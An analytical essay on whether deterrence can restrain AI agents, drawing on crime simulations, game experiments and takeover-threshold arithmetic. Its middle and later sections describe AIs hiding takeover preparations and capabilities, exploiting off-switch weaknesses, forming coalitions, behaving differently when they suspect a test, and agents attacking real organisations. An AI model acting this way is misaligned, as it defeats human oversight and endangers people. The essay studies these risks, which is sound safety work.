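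In the third study, victims and witnesses could report a crime from anywhere, and a proven report brought an immediate penalty. Hyland-Wood and colleagues found that, in the median case, a punished agent offended again one game hour later. Agents acted once an hour, so this was usually its next turn. One agent, Anchor, committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions.

This leaves open whether punishment can deter AI agents. Anchor's profile told it to "manufacture productive conflict", and its reasoning treated being reported as more of that conflict, so L, in the terms used earlier, was hardly a loss to it.

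The penalty was also too small. An act of intimidation earned an agent 80 points of influence, which raised its pay, and the agent lost 210 if a report of it was proven. But agents reported only about a third of crimes, so even when every genuine report led to a penalty, the average loss was about 69 points, and crime was profitable by Becker's condition. A penalty of 250 points would have made it unprofitable, but nobody knows whether that would have changed Anchor's behavior. It may not have, since turning off the benefits of influence in the second study didn't clearly reduce crime.

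Results from the other nine agents give a little more support to deterrence. They committed 28 crimes when proof depended on witnesses and 11 when a signed record of every action made proof certain. But each condition had only five runs, and the instructions also told agents how certain proof was. Offenders also committed 32 crimes in revenge against agents who had reported them.

When the software blocked criminal actions, no crimes occurred. This kind of prevention works whatever an agent's goals are, as long as someone has thought to block every harmful action. Hyland-Wood and colleagues have an interest in this result because they designed the system that did the blocking, but they registered their plans before each study and published all the data.

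The fourth study bears more directly on Hadfield's argument. Its agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the town's records and cheated. It erased 71 crimes by its own agents, rejected all 42 complaints about them, and punished innocent agents on the basis of 55 false reports. When the official procedure failed, the agents of the other organisations kept filing complaints and didn't organise a punishment of their own. None of them proposed expelling an agent of the cheating organisation, although they could have.

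Other experiments have mixed results. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite one in which AI agents making single decisions committed fewer simulated crimes when they expected heavier punishment. In another, a market of 18 agents did better with a mediator who guaranteed both sides of each trade than with costly sanctions or a court.

### Does the future matter to an AI?

Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI keeps the peace because it values future trade. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, some with GPT-5.2 and some with another person. Each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if neither did. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the cooperator got nothing. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another.

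People who couldn't chat with the AI cooperated in 49% of rounds. One conversation before each game raised this to 84%. When players could chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person, but this difference was borderline significant and faded in later games. The AI usually began by cooperating and rarely defected first.

That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the AI was protecting its future income. Anwar and Georgalos cite earlier experiments in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hardly responded to changes in the chance of another round. An agent deterred by the loss of V should cooperate less when the game is likely to end soon. If newer models also ignore the chance of another round, they probably cooperate because of their training.

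People may also be too trusting. When they could chat before every round, 40% of those paired with an AI played as if they would always cooperate, compared with 15% of those paired with a human. Across the experiment, people carried out only about half of their threats to punish. An AI that noticed this could defect against a forgiving partner and earn 37 points a round instead of 30.

To be deterred by V, an agent has to work out what V is. Against a partner who never forgives, defecting earns 37 points once and 17 a round afterwards, for an average total of 105. Cooperating earns 30 a round, for an average total of 150. But an agent that looks only at the current round will always defect, because defecting earns 37 rather than 30 if the partner cooperates, and 17 rather than 0 if the partner defects. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot,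 provably*, tested this with the model Qwen 3.5-27B. The model failed to sustain cooperation when it predicted its partner's next move and chose the best reply, but succeeded when it inferred the partner's strategy and compared plans over many rounds.

An AI could be too short-sighted for the threat of lost trade to deter it, and better planning would make the threat more effective. But an AI that plans well will also notice when people are about to stop being useful to it.

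### Does it believe the penalty is real?

Suppose testers tell an AI it is in a simulation, but a setup mistake has connected it to the internet. It could break into a real company's computers without expecting a penalty, because it thinks the company doesn't exist.

A penalty can deter only an agent that believes its situation is real. Suppose an AI would gain $2 million from a violation but has a 50% chance of being caught and losing a $10 million stake. Its expected loss is $5 million, which would normally be enough to deter it. But if it thinks there is only a 30% chance that the stake is real, and it values completing the task whether or not the stake is real, its expected loss falls to $1.5 million. That is less than the gain, so it commits the violation.

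An AI that makes the opposite mistake, suspecting that a real situation is a test, may hold back from misbehaving because it expects someone to be watching. Testers therefore have a reason to make tests look real. But the more realistic tests become, the more easily an AI can mistake a real hospital or bank for part of one.

Training can make attacks on real systems less common. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, in which agents in a cybersecurity test took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In replays, newer Claude models began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time, compared with 83% for the original model. This is good evidence of improvement unless the newer models recognised the replay as a test.

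### Law-abiding, or good at finding gaps?

Hadfield and her co-authors distinguish normative competence from normative compliance, which means following a community's rules even when nobody is likely to punish a violation. An agent can be competent without being compliant, and it would then know which rules people enforce and therefore which ones they don't. Wynn and colleagues warn that models skilled at adopting social conventions could deceive people more easily by appearing to fit in.

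*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) contrasts Holmes's bad man with an agent that takes an "internal point of view" toward law, an idea associated with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. This agent treats a law as a reason to act, so it obeys even without a sanction. The article cites work by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues on "law-following AI", which developers would design to obey human laws. Giving an AI this or any other disposition to obey the law would be a form of alignment.

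Even an AI that tried to obey the law would need normative competence. No list of laws can settle whether a purchasing agent should drop a supplier that people on social media accuse of tax evasion, or one that a lower court has found guilty. Hadfield objects to relying only on fixed rules because communities keep changing and reinterpreting them, so an agent has to work out what they require at the time. An agent that couldn't do this might refuse to deal with honest firms or keep paying dishonest ones.

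Deterrence and law-following AI therefore both require the normative competence she describes, but that competence doesn't make deterrence any safer against a capable AI that doesn't care about the rules. Normative competence will probably improve as models become more capable, because reading people well is useful for almost any job and companies have commercial reasons to want it. Companies have less reason to pay for an agent that obeys rules nobody enforces, since in the toner example that obedience would cost the customer $2,400 an order.

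## At what level of capability would deterrence stop working?

No test score could mark the point where deterrence fails, because an AI's power over people depends on its circumstances as well as its skills. Salib and Goldstein sort AIs into three levels, mainly by how a conflict with people would go:

- **Low power:** People can reliably control the AI, however much its goals conflict with theirs. Salib and Goldstein's example is GPT-4, which its developer could turn off instantly.
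- **Moderate power:** The AI has some chance of escaping or ending human control, but would risk a lot by trying.
- **High power:** The AI could reliably overpower humanity if it chose to.

Incentives matter most when an AI has a middle level of capability. People don't need to bargain with an AI they can switch off, and they have nothing to threaten a very powerful AI with.

Salib and Goldstein expect the middle level to cover a very wide range of capability. An AI that could persuade people to help it, or copy itself across the internet, would not count as low power, because it would already be too hard to control. Even a superintelligence might not count as high power if it still gained from trade. An AI could disregard the damage from a war only if its weapons were so fast that people had no time to wreck power stations and chip factories as they lost.

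Deterrence can fail before an AI is nearly certain of winning. If the AI has little to lose and a great deal to gain, a small chance of winning may be enough to make an attack worthwhile.

### When is the gamble worthwhile?

Suppose seizing power is worth W to an AI, a failed attempt costs it L, and a lawful life is worth V, which it gives up by attacking. If its chance of success is p, an attack is worth pW − (1 − p)L on average. The AI does better to stay lawful when

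p < (V + L)/(W + L)

The table below gives the limits when W is 1000 and L is 10. These values are only an illustration, since nobody knows how to measure these quantities for a real AI. The last three columns show how large L would have to be to deter an AI with a better chance.

| Value of lawful life (V) | AI stays lawful if its chance is below | L needed at a 50% chance | L needed at a 90% chance | L needed at a 99% chance |
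| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2% | 980 | 8,900 | 98,000 |
| 100 | 11% | 800 | 8,000 | 89,000 |
| 900 | 90% | 0 | 0 | 9,000 |

Much of the disagreement about deterrence is about which row we will be in. Optimists expect AIs to get most of what they want lawfully, like Barnett's AI that takes a job and buys paperclips. Pessimists such as Yudkowsky and Byrnes expect V to be much smaller than W, because an AI with open-ended goals could always use whatever people still own. Two people could therefore agree that an AI would have a 30% chance of success if it tried to seize power, but disagree about whether it would try.

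V also depends on trust. If an AI in the bottom row thinks there is a 50% chance that people will later take everything it has, its lawful life is worth 450, and the limit falls from 90% to 46%.

Larger penalties help less as the AI gets stronger, because it becomes less likely to fail and incur them. In the middle row, deterring an AI with a 99% chance of success would take a penalty worth 89 times as much as seizing power. It is hard to imagine an AI owning anything it would value that highly.

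People could instead raise V, the value to the AI of a lawful life. An AI with a 50% chance of succeeding would stay lawful if V were above 495, and one with a 90% chance would need V above 899. So as an AI grows stronger, deterrence may still work, but only if people give the AI so much that they keep very little.

### Does it still need people?

An AI gains less from seizing power if the things it seizes soon stop working. Suppose the power stations and chip factories would fail without human workers, so that W is 100 instead of 1000. The limit in the top row rises from 2% to 18%. In the middle row it rises to 100%, so the AI would stay lawful even if it were almost sure to win. Dependence can matter more than capability here, which fits Mohseni's result that people's leverage comes from what the AI needs from them and the damage they can do to it.

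But this assumes that people would stop working after a takeover. An AI that controlled the food supply could force them to keep the power stations running. An AI's dependence on human workers therefore protects people better against extermination than against being ruled by the AI.

Mohseni also expects the damage people can do to shrink relative to what an AI produces. On AXRP, Filan suggested that it might not, because richer AIs would have more valuable things for people to destroy. If a saboteur could wreck a data centre worth $1 billion today and one worth $100 billion later, the damage would grow a hundredfold without the saboteur getting any better. Assadi added that insurgents often make victory expensive for a much stronger side. Filan conceded that AIs might also be far better at security, and an AI could spread its computers over many sites so that no single loss mattered much.

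### Can it hide its preparations?

An AI would probably have to keep its preparations for a takeover secret, even though a successful takeover wouldn't have to stay secret. It might need to acquire computers, money or weapons without alarming anyone, and it might already have been hiding how capable it is.

To make this harder, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to AI rights. AIs would have to log what they used computing power for, cooperate with monitoring and share copies of their weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). They could not invest in weapons or political influence, or improve their own capabilities without human oversight. The law might even bar them from getting better at some jobs that people still do best, so that they would keep needing people.

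Ordinary damages wouldn't enforce these duties, because many violations would harm nobody at the time. Suppose an AI in the middle row has a 10% chance of seizing power, just below its limit of 11%. It secretly buys computers that would raise its chance to 12%. An attack would then be worth about 111, compared with 100 for staying lawful. If regulators have a 50% chance of finding and confiscating the computers, they also need to impose a fine of more than 11 to deter the purchase.

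Salib and Goldstein propose setting penalties according to how much a violation helps an AI become ungovernable. They recognise that penalties could be so harsh that AIs couldn't trade productively, but note that an unusually competent agent can follow rules more easily. A regulator would also have to estimate how much each purchase changed the AI's chances of becoming ungovernable, and the AI would probably know more about that than the regulator.

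### Can it disable the enforcers?

Some people have proposed a global off-switch, a set of linked systems for shutting down every copy of a dangerous AI. Critics doubt that anyone could build a perfect one, but Salib and Goldstein point out that it wouldn't have to be perfect to deter an AI.

Suppose an AI would have a 50% chance of seizing power without a switch. A switch that works 80% of the time cuts this to 10%, which is just low enough to deter an AI in the middle row. If the AI finds a weakness and the switch now works only half the time, its chance rises to 25% and attacking becomes the better option. To deter an AI in the top row, the switch would have to work at least 96% of the time. A small flaw in the enforcement system can therefore matter more than a large increase in general ability.

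Salib and Goldstein's other suggestion is a "dead-hand" system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. This would reduce what the AI could win. If it lowered W from 1000 to 300, the limit in the middle row would rise from 11% to 35%. They think the system would hurt AIs much more than people, because most ordinary computing doesn't need the most advanced chips. That difference would shrink as hospitals and power companies came to rely on AI. A patient AI could also stockpile chips before it attacked.

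### How many rivals does it have?

Rival AIs can help people defend themselves, but they can also join an attack, so the strongest group that could form matters more than the strongest single AI. For example, ten AIs in the top row might each have a 1% chance of seizing power alone. Each would stay lawful because its chance is below the 2% limit. If they had a 50% chance together, each would get a tenth of the prize. With W at 100, splitting the prize raises each AI's limit to 18%, but 50% is still above it, so they would all do better by attacking together.

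Distrust could prevent such a group from forming. If each of the other nine AIs had a 20% chance of reporting the plot, the chance that nobody reported it would be only about 13%. The chance of success would fall to about 7%, and the plot would no longer be worth joining. People could encourage distrust by rewarding AIs that reported others, though this probably wouldn't work on copies of one model that shared the same goals.

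Salib and Goldstein also mention that there might be no rival AIs because the first to reach human level could attract so much investment that nobody would pay to develop others.

### Could progress be too fast?

Guive Assadi thinks AI property rights would protect people better if AI developed slowly, because AIs would then have time to become dependent on human laws and businesses. He doesn't expect AIs to go straight from being too primitive to take part in the economy to being too advanced to need it, because their skills are too uneven. When he wrote, some models could beat almost any professional in programming contests but struggled to book a flight.

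The main threat to this picture is a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI software, which then speeds up the next improvement. Assadi relies on a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, set out in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*. The key number is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

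A simplified version shows why this matters so much. Suppose AIs do all the research, research speeds up in proportion to software efficiency, and the first doubling takes a year:

| r | Time for the second doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 years | About 1,000 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | About 3 years and 4 months |

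Assadi calls the estimates of r extremely noisy. The one he trusts most is also the lowest. It comes from the chess program Stockfish, which has detailed records of programmers' contributions. Research on soybean yields typically has an r below 1, while estimates for semiconductors range from 2.5 to 5. He guesses there is about a 50% chance that r has recently been above 1 for AI.

Assadi then lowers his forecast because recent progress has also relied on more chips and more data. During a software intelligence explosion, there would be no time to build many more chips, and AIs would have to produce all their own data. An AI can learn more about chess from data it produces itself, but it can't discover new facts about geography that way. His final estimate is a 5 to 10% chance of such an explosion.

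The objection about chips and data is good, but the drop from 50% to 5–10% is a judgement, not a result of the model. Experts also disagree about whether AI research is heading towards full automation. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop on the subject, Toner, Beers and colleagues describe some observers who see signs that it is coming and others who see only a mundane extension of existing software tools.

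Even without an intelligence explosion, AI progress could be too fast for deterrence to work. Salib and Goldstein note that legal change is slow, and that people might lose their economic advantages over AIs within years instead of decades. An off-switch may also stop working within a year as models become more capable.

Fast progress also changes when an AI would want to attack. An AI in the middle row with a 5% chance of success today should stay lawful, but if it expects a 50% chance in three years, it may be waiting. Its good behaviour now would then be poor evidence of how it will behave later. An AI that expects developers to replace it next month might attack now, even with a tiny chance of success, because staying lawful is worth very little to it.

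A plan that relies on deterrence to buy time risks delaying a war until the AI is strong enough to be certain of winning it. Salib and Goldstein accept that AI rights could have this effect. Suppose that without rights there would be a war now, which people would have a 60% chance of winning. With rights there would be peace, unless the AI later became overwhelmingly strong and attacked. Rights would make people safer only if the chance of that attack were below 40%, which is their chance of losing a war now.

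The answer also depends on how likely war would be without AI rights. Salib and Goldstein assume in their model that it would be practically certain. If the chance were only 50%, people would have an 80% chance of staying safe without granting rights, so rights would make them safer only by keeping the risk of a later attack below 20%.

### Fraud and seizing power

Deterrence could stop working against ordinary fraud long before it stopped working against attempts to seize power. An AI that commits fraud only has to avoid detection. It doesn't need weapons or its own chip factories, and it doesn't have to defeat anyone.

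A detection rate of just 1% would deter an AI in the middle row from a fraud worth 1 if the penalty were the loss of everything, 110 in all. But courts don't usually ruin an offender for a small fraud. With a fine of 2, enforcers would have to catch more than half of such frauds to deter them. An AI that moved money faster than auditors could check might soon bring the detection rate below half.

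Unpunished fraud could also make a takeover more likely, since an AI could spend the money on computers. However, deterrence could fail to prevent a takeover while it still prevented fraud. If a bank recorded and checked every payment an AI made, the AI might never steal a dollar, but those records wouldn't deter a takeover if the AI could disable the police and the courts.

The table compares four situations. Its entries are judgements about what seems most likely, and details such as the AIs' goals could change them.

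| | AI agents in late 2026 | Many rival AIs that need people | Many rival AIs that don't need people | One AI after a software explosion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does it need human work? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, until it has enough robots |
| Could people detect violations? | Often | Sometimes | Mostly with help from AIs | Rarely |
| Could people punish it? | Yes | Usually | Only with help from AIs | Probably not |
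| Would rivals get in its way? | Perhaps | Yes, unless they join it | Yes, unless they join it | No |
| Would people have time to adapt? | Unclear | Yes, if progress is slow | Perhaps | No |
| Does deterrence prevent fraud? | Sometimes | Sometimes | If AIs punish fraud against people | Probably not |
| Does deterrence prevent a takeover? | Hardly tested | Yes, if lawful life is good enough | Only if AIs protect people's property | Probably not |

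In the last column, the AI would have brilliant software but the same factories as before. It would still need people to run them, so it might prefer to avoid conflict until robots could replace those workers. This could give people more time, but only if they noticed what had happened and the AI couldn't threaten or trick them into building the robots.

### How dependent is AI on people now?

Mohseni recommends tracking both AI capability and how much of the labour, chips and power that AI uses still depends on people. No single figure measures that dependence, but several recent ones are relevant.

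The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

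That is a very fast rise, but it doesn't mean AI is 41% independent of people. The index covers only projects that a freelancer can do on a computer, so it leaves out mining, construction and repairs. It also measures how well AI can replace people in work that people want done, which may be quite different from the work an AI would need to keep itself running.

AI companies have also looked at how much their own research depends on people. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that some parts of AI research and development were becoming automated, but people remained involved and it found no significant acceleration overall. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

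There is more evidence of acceleration at Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying the company's data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

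The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusions.

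METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. This is a reason to take a software explosion more seriously than Assadi did when he last revised his essay in January 2026. But it doesn't answer his main objection, because Anthropic could still get new chips and data from outside while METR was measuring its progress.

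The findings about Google and Anthropic may not conflict, since the companies could be at different stages and the two studies measured different things. Google's position has also shifted. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

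Outside the AI companies, people still slow down much of the work. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 software firms in which developers wrote much more code with AI agents, but the firms didn't release more software. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, which appears to be a French account of the same study, reports that requests for review almost doubled and reviews took 49% longer.

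Dependence on human review gives people less leverage than it seems to. Firms have people review code to make sure it works and does what they asked. An AI working for itself would still have to find its own mistakes, but it wouldn't need anybody's approval. Requiring a person to approve 88% of an AI's work is a useful safeguard while the AI is under control, but it doesn't mean the AI would be helpless without that person.

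Human physical work would be harder for an AI to replace. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory. Chips and power stations also need people to build and repair them. For now, an AI that seized power would have to keep a great many people working, which lowers what it could gain. How long that protection lasts depends much more on progress in robotics than on how well AI writes code, though faster AI research could speed up robotics too.
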